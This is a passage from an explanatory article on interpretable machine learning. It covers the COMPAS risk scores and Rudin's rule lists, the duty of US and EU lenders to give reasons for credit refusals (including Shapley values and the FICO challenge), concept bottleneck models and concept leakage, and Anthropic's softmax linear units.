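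Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race once they remove their estimate of the age effect. They had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and they describe their formula as a conjecture. The company's documentation says the effect of age is linear. An outsider with the actual COMPAS formula could settle the question in minutes.

Publishing a formula would not make it fair. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists had almost the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS, with more false alarms for black defendants, although race was not an input. The lists use the number of past crimes, which averaged 4.4 for black defendants in the data and 2.6 for white defendants. Holsinger and colleagues add that if two groups are rearrested at different rates, a score that predicts equally well for both must have different error rates.

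The records also show new charges, which depend on policing as well as crime. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, that difference affects both the prior record and the outcome, and any model trained on them will reproduce it. With the rule list, a defence lawyer can at least see that a fourth prior offence changes the prediction and argue that it shouldn't.

### Rudin's case for readable models

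Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She sees ProPublica's regression as an example of the danger of such explanations, because it was a separate model that may not have relied on the same information as COMPAS.

Rudin also points out that a judge has to combine the score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers it could give a serious charge too little weight. The rule list also leaves out the current charge, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

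Long questionnaires also create more chances for clerical errors. Rudin calculates that if staff enter 1 per cent of answers incorrectly, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one mistake. Counting only the 28 inputs to the general score, the share is about a quarter. Officials can make mistakes with short public formulas too, and Angelino and colleagues mention a transparent nine-factor score that was miscalculated in serious criminal cases, but a defendant who has the formula can find the error.

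Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. COMPAS would fail the stronger rule if judged by the accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions in Broward County. But a vendor could reply that ranking people by risk is the right measure, so a regulator would have to choose a measure before enforcing the rule.

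She has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs an opaque model. Much of that work involves tables with meaningful columns, though, where her case for interpretable models is strongest.

### Why simple models can be accurate

Rudin explains this record using the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given class that predict a task about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some complicated models that a simple model could closely approximate. The simple model would then be nearly as accurate and belong to the set too. If the set is large, many methods should also nearly tie, as they did in Florida.

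*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the main ones. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simpler class must be able to represent the more complex one well enough.

Noise here means that people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. No model that uses only those records can predict more than 60 of the outcomes correctly, however complicated it is. Whether someone reoffends also depends on later events, such as losing a job, that no questionnaire can record in advance.

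*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how noisy outcomes can lead to simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a complex model that fits one sample well may do badly on another. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as its best one, because as a class grows, the number of poor models increases exponentially faster than the number of good ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler class is then likely to contain models that are about as accurate.

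The argument makes Rudin's experience less surprising, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model for every dataset. A model that is close to the best in a simple class is little use if the whole class predicts poorly. In the TabArena benchmark, boosted trees beat additive models on average, so any Rashomon effect there was too small to close the gap.

The argument is harder to extend to images and text. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for raw images or other data whose individual inputs are not interpretable. Text is noisy, since many different words could plausibly come next, but a short list of rules almost certainly can't approximate a large language model, so the second condition fails. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) applies the Rashomon idea to explanations that language models write. The method works mainly on tabular data, and Li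 judges the explanations by how well they capture patterns in the data, which doesn't show how a language model computes its answer.

### Why the secret score stayed in use

The rule list was public by 2017, and a year later Rudin still described COMPAS as in widespread use. She thinks the main obstacle to replacing it is commercial, because there is no obvious way to make money from three free rules. The company that sells the score also doesn't suffer the consequences when a mistake keeps someone in prison.

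Rudin and colleagues acknowledge a case for trade secrecy. Northpointe put years of research into COMPAS, and companies might not do such work if competitors could copy the result. They answer that academics already build equally accurate models for free, so courts don't need to offer that incentive. Northpointe responded to ProPublica by disputing each claim of racial bias under its own definition of fairness, but according to Rudin and colleagues, it did not explain why courts benefit from a complicated or secret model.

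*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that problems with secret risk scores led to various lawsuits over the preceding decade. It warns that these scores may violate defendants' right to due process, partly because it is hard to check that a score was calculated from correct inputs.

Holsinger and colleagues, who say they have no ties to the vendor, offer a better reason to keep a long questionnaire. Probation officers use risk tools to find problems they can address, such as addiction or unemployment, and a rule list based on age and past crimes can't identify those. But few of the changeable factors that COMPAS records contribute to its risk score. An agency could keep the questions for planning treatment and calculate risk with a public formula.

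## Credit decisions, where the law requires reasons

Americans who are refused a loan have stronger rights than defendants assessed with COMPAS, who can't see how the software turned their answers into a score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976, Congress amended it to entitle refused applicants to specific reasons for the decision. The courts and a Senate report expected this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their finances or correct a lender's mistake.

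The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the main ones, so a lender can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The rules are looser in some cases. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million has to ask for them in writing.

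The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice may list "length of residence" without telling her whether hers was too short. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

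### From points to reasons

A scorecard makes this duty easy to meet because it already gives each factor its own points. The lender only has to decide what to compare the applicant's points with. The interpretation describes two acceptable comparisons: the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average.

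Suppose a lender scores five factors and approves anyone with at least 600 points. An applicant scores 570. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 150 | 155 | 5 | 185 | 35 |
| Share of card limits in use | 95 | 115 | 20 | 121 | 26 |
| Average age of accounts | 110 | 125 | 15 | 130 | 20 |
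| Recent applications for credit | 80 | 92 | 12 | 90 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 135 | 117 | −18 | 119 | −16 |
| Total | 570 | 604 | 34 | 645 | 75 |

If the lender gives three reasons and compares her with people who just passed, the notice might read:

1. Balances too high relative to card limits
2. Accounts opened too recently
3. Too many recent applications for credit

If the lender compares her with all applicants, the notice lists late payments first, followed by card balances and the age of her accounts, and it no longer mentions recent applications. In this example, many people near the pass mark have a few late payments, so her payment record is typical of that group but poor compared with applicants overall. Both notices are accurate and both methods are lawful. Even when anyone can read the model, the reasons depend on which group the lender chooses for the comparison.

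The notice also omits much of what she could learn from the scorecard. She was 30 points short. If her card balances matched those of applicants who barely passed, she would gain 20 points and still fail. If her accounts were also as old as theirs, she would gain another 15 and pass with 605. The lender can work this out in a minute, but Regulation B doesn't require it to tell her.

Credit decisions often have more than one stage. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer refuses her after reading the file, the reasons have to come from what the officer reviewed. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to name the bankruptcy. Many lenders also buy a score from another company, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to disclose the main factors that lowered it, but they must still give their own reasons for the refusal.

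### Reasons from a boosted-tree model

Boosted trees don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor. High card balances might lower one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 60, depending on the rest of the file. To get a list of reasons, a lender can use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Lundberg and Lee adapted them into SHAP, a widely used method for explaining machine-learning models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

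The method starts from the average score and adds the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each one moves the score. The size of each change can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n*, the result is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is a set of inputs already added. *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when it uses the applicant's own values for the inputs in *S* and other people's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

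Suppose a model has only two inputs, card balances and age of accounts. The average score is 640. With the applicant's high balances and other people's account ages, the average is 620. With her young accounts and other people's balances, it is 630. With both of her own values, the score is 570, because the model has learned to treat the combination as especially risky.

If balances come first, they lower her score by 20 points, and her young accounts then lower it by 50. If the accounts come first, they lower it by 10 and the balances by 60. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for balances and −30 for accounts, which together account for the 70-point gap between her score and the average. The notice would list card balances first and the age of her accounts second.

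With 23 inputs, there are about 8.4 million possible sets *S*, and trying them all for every applicant would be slow. A version of SHAP designed for trees uses their branch structure to calculate the values without trying every set.

On a scorecard, this procedure gives the same results as the official methods. Each factor changes an additive score by the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are added, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points. Averaging over applicants who barely passed gives the CFPB's first method, and averaging over all applicants gives the second. Regulation B allows any other method whose results are substantially similar, which gives a lender a reasonable argument for using Shapley values. But a boosted-tree model doesn't assign points to each factor, so nobody can run the official methods on it to check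 the similarity directly.

The two kinds of reasons differ most when inputs interact. In the example, the combination of high balances and young accounts lowers the score by 40 points beyond their separate effects, and the Shapley method, by convention, splits those 40 points equally between them. The resulting explanation can fail a test of faithfulness. It assigns 40 points to card balances, but replacing the applicant's balances with other people's raises her score by an average of 60, from 570 to 630. On the scorecard, the predicted and actual changes always match. The boosted-tree applicant could also expect to pass by fixing either problem alone, which a ranked list of two reasons wouldn't show.

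Correlated inputs cause another difference. One version of the method fills in missing values from people who resemble the applicant. It can then assign an effect to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to name a factor it didn't score. The alternative, filling in the values at random, can create impossible people, such as someone whose oldest account is two years old but whose accounts average nine years old. The model's scores for these people still affect the reasons given to the real applicant.

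The underlying models may also rely on different information. A scorecard and a boosted-tree model could be about equally accurate overall and both reject the same applicant, but based on different parts of her file. Two lenders could then give her different reasons and both be truthful.

### FICO's 2018 challenge

A lender could avoid these difficulties by using a readable model, so it matters how much less accurate that model would be. FICO set up a public test in 2018, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record had 23 inputs drawn mostly from credit reports, such as the number of months since the last late payment. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind at some point in the first two years. About 52 per cent of the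 borrowers did.

FICO expected entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin describe how Rudin's group at Duke University concluded that an opaque model was unnecessary and entered a readable one instead. Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments. Within each group, it adds up points for the applicant's values and converts the total into a risk score for that group. It then combines the ten scores into an overall probability. A loan officer can find the group that contributes most to the risk, then open it to see which entries are responsible.

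Rudin and Radin report that this model was about as accurate as the best opaque models. Both kinds tend to be a little over 70 per cent accurate on this dataset, so an opaque model had little room to do better. The IBM Research team that won first prize also used a readable model, made of short logical rules. The Duke group received a separate recognition award.

The data suited readable models because FICO had already condensed long credit histories into 23 columns with clear meanings, one of which was a risk estimate from an outside source. Entrants couldn't see how that estimate was calculated, so a model that used it wasn't fully readable. Ten thousand records are also few for a large lender, which might earn a lot from one extra percentage point of accuracy. The contest shows that a readable model can compete on a realistic credit problem, but a lender would have to repeat the comparison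 on its own records.

### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

Some lenders had already moved to models they couldn't easily explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told them that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence.

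In a note at the end of the circular, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate them, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. A strict reading of the note would rule out some models altogether. However, the CFPB didn't specify a test that explanations had to pass, and it didn't mention Shapley values.

In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, published in the Federal Register the following April (CFPB, 2024). Regulation B's sample notices include a checklist of common reasons, such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided", and the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest entry when it isn't the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes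 that the profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of reducing credit limits based partly on purchases at pawn shops and night clubs.

Neither circular is still in force as guidance. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May, along with 65 other documents. The agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. The notice described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but a year later the National Consumer Law Center's library still marked the 2022 CFPB circular as withdrawn.

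The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars explained that duty but created no new obligations. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination and special lending programmes. The amended regulation still requires accurate reasons.

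One amendment removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without any intent to discriminate. An applicant can learn from a notice that her profession counted against her, but under the new rule she would have a weaker case if the lender's use of professions excluded more women than men. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the amendments in federal court on 29 October.

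The withdrawal therefore leaves lenders with the same duty but less official advice about post-hoc explanations, and probably less risk of CFPB enforcement. Other federal regulators and state officials can still act. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help someone whose file contains an error, but a full list of the data doesn't show which entries affected the decision.

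### The European judgment on credit scoring

European law starts from a person's right to information about how her data is used. The leading case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to receive about such automated decisions.

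On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

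That could mean telling the applicant with 570 points that lower card balances and older accounts would together have raised her score to 605. This is more useful than an American notice that only names "card balances" and "age of accounts". A lender can also produce it for almost any model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

Under this judgment, a readable model is neither necessary nor sufficient. A lender that sends the applicant its whole scorecard, with hundreds of entries and no guidance, might not meet the standard. A lender with an opaque model might meet it if the lender correctly reports what would have changed the decision and explains the principles the model applied to the applicant's data.

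Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as the makers of COMPAS do. The Court rejected a general exemption for trade secrets, though it didn't order companies to publish their algorithms. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

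### What the duty leaves to the lender

The requirement to give reasons favours scorecards, which produce them by simple subtraction, and it may be part of why FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. It also creates a market for tools that extract reasons from other models. Neither American nor European law prescribes the type of model, so a lender can choose the most accurate one and later add Shapley values or statements of what would have changed the result.

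Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models that perform no better than readable ones would regulate the choice of model itself. If performance were judged by accuracy on the FICO contest data, the ban would probably have required something like the Duke model. ECOA does not require lenders to compare opaque models with readable ones.

An applicant also has little chance of detecting a false reason. If a lender scores her profession but gives "income" as the reason, the letter looks normal. Only someone with access to the model and the authority to test it can catch the mistake. That person can recalculate a scorecard's reasons from its table of points, but for a boosted-tree model they first have to decide which version of the Shapley calculation counts as accurate, and Regulation B doesn't specify one.

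## Image classifiers that reason through named concepts

Unlike the columns of a credit file, pixels have no names. The designer of an interpretable image classifier therefore has to choose a set of named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and train a model to describe each image in those terms.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an old design for classifying images through named concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A neural network scores the image on each concept. A second, smaller model predicts the label from those scores alone, which is why the layer of scores is called the bottleneck.

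Suppose a classifier has to choose between a black tern and a common tern using two concepts. The weights here are invented.

| Concept | Score from the image | Weight for black tern | Weight for common tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black underparts | 0.1 | +3 | −2 |
| Forked tail | 0.9 | +1 | +2 |

The black tern gets 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and the common tern gets −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6, so the model predicts a common tern. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees that the bird's underparts are black but in shadow. She changes the first score to 1. The totals become 3.9 and −0.2, and the prediction changes to black tern. She still can't see why the network missed the black underparts.

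### Training with two losses

Every training image needs a label and a value for each concept. The task loss measures errors in the predicted label, and the concept loss measures errors in the concept scores. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. "Independent" training fits the two models separately and gives the second one the true concept values. "Sequential" training fits the concept network first, then fits the second model to its output, mistakes included. "Joint" training fits both at once by minimising

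$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $c_{ij}$ is the true value of concept *j*. The function *g* turns the image into concept scores, and *f* turns those scores into a label. λ sets how much concept errors count during training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network with no named concepts. When λ is small, training can move a concept score away from the concept's true value if that makes the predicted label more accurate.

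### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two problems. One used 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Model | Knee grade (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
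|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knee X-rays, the readable models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. Radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concept labels gave the models an advantage. Koh and colleagues call the results on bird images comparable, but that overstates how well the independent and sequential models did, because they made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network.

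The concept models also made fewer errors when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one kind of scene for training and another for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint model.

A developer could instead train an ordinary network and look for the concepts afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal activity. The probes got about 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the concept models.

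### What corrections achieve

Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers took those values from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist working with the model. They acknowledge that only a study with people could show whether a doctor and a model together do better than either alone.

The order in which a person corrects concepts affects how quickly the model's error falls. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the error in classifying birds took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when the person started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. Correcting all the concepts brought the error to zero.

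That last result is less impressive than it sounds. The bird attributes are noisy, so researchers usually replace them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, they label every crow "black wings". Each species then has one fixed list of attributes, and someone who corrects the whole list has nearly identified the species. Shin and colleagues point out that some black terns have white underparts. For those birds, the model tends to get the species right only if it gets the colour wrong, so an accurate correction can spoil a correct prediction. They also found that entering "no" for parts of the bird hidden from view, a common practice, raised the error more than sevenfold in photographs where the model had initially predicted every concept correctly.

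Corrections also do little if the predicted label doesn't depend much on the concept scores. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the knee data, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a consistent pattern: models that concentrate their evidence in the right concepts improve more after true corrections and worsen more after false ones.

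### Prototype networks

Another design compares parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes. *IAIA-BL* (2021) applies it to breast X-rays. The network learns typical appearances of a tumour's edge, such as the spikes around a "spiculated" mass, and measures how closely patches of a new image resemble each one. It uses these similarities to score three types of edge, then combines the scores into a probability of cancer. The version in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) started with 15 prototypes and kept 11 after the researchers removed duplicates. A doctor can judge whether a patch and its matching prototype look alike, but the network's measure of similarity is still opaque. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), two other prototype networks for breast masses reached accuracies of 0.89 and 0.87, though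 those figures alone don't show whether using prototypes lowered accuracy. IAIA-BL also needed experts to mark the relevant regions and edge types in a private dataset.

### Labels cost money, and lists have gaps

Labelling 112 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgments. For medical images, specialists have to make them. Koh and colleagues argue that the labelling can still be worthwhile if a doctor is already looking at the scan and the labels reduce the number of patients needed for training, as they did for knee scans.

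Collecting more labels doesn't help if nobody knows which concepts are missing. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts on artificial data in which they controlled what determined the label. Correcting all of the model's concept predictions brought the error to zero when the list included every relevant concept, but left about 13 per cent of label predictions wrong when half of those concepts were hidden.

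### Concept leakage

Many concept models are surprisingly accurate even when their concept lists are incomplete. The reason is often concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A model that used only the concepts should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but the model was right 69 per cent of the time.

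The extra information came from the concept network's degrees of confidence. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so the network might give it a 10 per cent chance of being a 4, but give a 0 only a 0.1 per cent chance. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second model can use the difference to infer which digit the image probably shows. This happened even though the researchers had trained the concept network separately, before using it for the odd-or-even task.

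Leakage undermines both the explanation and the correction. If a score called "increased tremors" leads a model to predict Parkinson's disease, a doctor can't conclude that tremors are responsible for the prediction, because the score may also encode other information about the patient. If she changes the score, she also changes any other information it encodes.

Adding an unnamed slot for information that the named concepts leave out doesn't reliably solve this. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label depended on three independent facts, and the model had named concepts for only two. The model still achieved an AUC of 0.999, although the true yes-or-no values of those two facts support only 0.875. When an unnamed slot was added, the third fact wasn't consistently captured there, and the named scores still contained traces of it. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also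 failed.

Rounding every score to yes or no is a blunter fix. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that it reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent on tasks where the concepts were uninformative, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that models with rounded scores cannot leak, by definition. Rounding does remove the information in the confidence levels, but Mahinpei and colleagues disagree that it rules out leakage, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can jointly reveal a lot about an image.

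Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. They added a penalty that pulls each score towards the value its concept alone would predict. In one test, the model had to recognise an object's shape using concepts that described its other properties. A standard concept model was 99.9 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9 per cent under the strictest penalty, so nearly all of the standard model's success had come from leakage. In a test on bird images, where the concept list included slightly under half of the attribute groups, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. Comparing a leaky concept model with an ordinary network therefore underestimates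 how much accuracy is lost with a real bottleneck, by an amount that depends on which concepts are in the list.

### Side channels

Designers can add a side channel, which passes information that the named concepts don't capture directly from the image to the final prediction. The part of the prediction that no concept accounts for is often called the residual. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, explain that such models can often match the accuracy of ordinary networks whatever concepts they use. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the concepts, because in the extreme case the prediction comes entirely from the side channel and the concepts have no effect on it.

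Debot and Marra propose measuring how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same for 60 per cent of images, the predictions for the other 40 per cent depended on unnamed information. Existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Penalising this during training made them rely more on the concepts and respond better to corrections.

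A model may still need the side channel even when its list of concepts is complete. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of them can represent that rule, so a model with a readable linear final step has to send part of the answer through the side channel. Using a neural network as the final step would let the model learn the rule from the concepts alone, but nobody could read that step. Koh and colleagues add that a side channel makes corrections less clean, because it may carry its own version of the concept a person has just changed.

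### When another AI model supplies the concepts

Newer systems automate concept labelling to avoid its cost. A language model such as GPT-3 receives the names of the classes and lists concepts that might distinguish them. Then a vision-language model, which relates images to text, estimates how well each concept fits each training image. The result resembles a concept bottleneck model, but no person has labelled the concepts in the images.

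Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the concepts' names matter. In one test they gave these models random strings of letters as concepts, and in another they used terms from Roman law. Accuracy on 100 everyday image classes stayed above 85 per cent.

The explanation is simple algebra. Many of these models multiply the image's features *z* by one table of weights to get concept scores, then multiply the scores by another to get the label:

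$$W_f\,(W_c\,z) = (W_f W_c)\,z = W z$$

The two tables combine into one, and training can find much the same *W* whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to prevent this. Nonsense concepts then reduced accuracy by about 25 points, which they take as evidence that predictions now depend on the concepts. The step reduced the problem, but much of it remained. The model scored 85.5 per cent with sensible concepts, so it must still have scored about 60 per cent with nonsense ones, when guessing would score 1 per cent.

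Their model scored lower than a classifier without a bottleneck, which reached 91.3 per cent. With the best pairing of image network and vision-language model, the gap shrank to half a percentage point, with their model at 96.1 per cent and the classifier without a bottleneck at 96.6. That difference would be negligible for a model with readable concepts, but Tapli and colleagues say these models still need checking for leakage.

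Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) checked the concepts directly in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used artificial images of shapes, such as a red striped square, with known concepts and 36 possible classes. They first let each model learn its own final step, then replaced that step with the correct rule, which classifies a shape that scores as red, striped and square as a red striped square. If each score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should barely change.

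| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with learned final step | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, with a random 25% wrong | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 (vision-language model) | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 99% | 54% |
| True labels, but on images in a different style | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 100% | 4% |

Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but consistent mistakes did not cancel out. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the classifier learns a "boat" concept that means water, and the learned final step compensates so well that the error goes unnoticed. The test puts Grounding DINO at a disadvantage because it learned from natural photographs and often failed to detect anything in images of plain geometric shapes. Results on real photographs may be better,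 but checking them in the same way requires the human labels that the method was meant to avoid.

So concepts taken from another AI model don't reliably match their names, and accuracy is almost useless for detecting mismatches. Evaluations are starting to address this problem. For example, *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts a prediction as a success only if the label is right and the concepts behind it meet three quality criteria.

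### Where a list exists

Knee arthritis is an almost ideal case for concept models because doctors had already agreed on a short list of signs and defined the grade by them. Skin disease suits them less well. Shin and colleagues used a set of skin images that experts had annotated in detail, and about 29 per cent of the predictions were still wrong after every concept was corrected. They suspect that the limited set of concepts partly explains the errors.

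Concept bottlenecks work as long as someone can list the concepts that matter and check that the scores match them. This is possible for knee X-rays but much harder for open-ended text, though the developers of Steerling-8B have tried it.

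## Transformers redesigned to be readable: experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to make transformers easier to read without listing any concepts in advance. They change the network so that training produces simpler parts, then work out what those parts do. The result is still much harder to read than a scorecard. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make a network easier to reverse-engineer, but still expected the task to be a major undertaking.

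### Making neurons compete

In a standard transformer, the non-linear function in a feedforward block treats each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues, working at Anthropic, replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number that neuron *i* passes to the function, and the fraction is the softmax. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one neuron carries a feature alone, as (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so the feature keeps almost all its strength. If the network spreads an equally strong feature over all four neurons, as (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the original strength. The function therefore favors putting important features on neurons of their own.

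The researchers tested the design at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). At each size, they picked 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model. An evaluator spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as readable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The evaluators were members of the team, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

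In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank, but they suggest that neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

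The researchers learned something from the readable neurons about how transformers divide work across layers. Many neurons in early layers assemble tokens into words. For example, three of them respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three responds to it in English. The team had made almost no progress on the early layers of standard models. Some neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract features, such as numbers that count people. Late layers often turn words back into tokens. For example, one neuron responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

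### The normalisation problem

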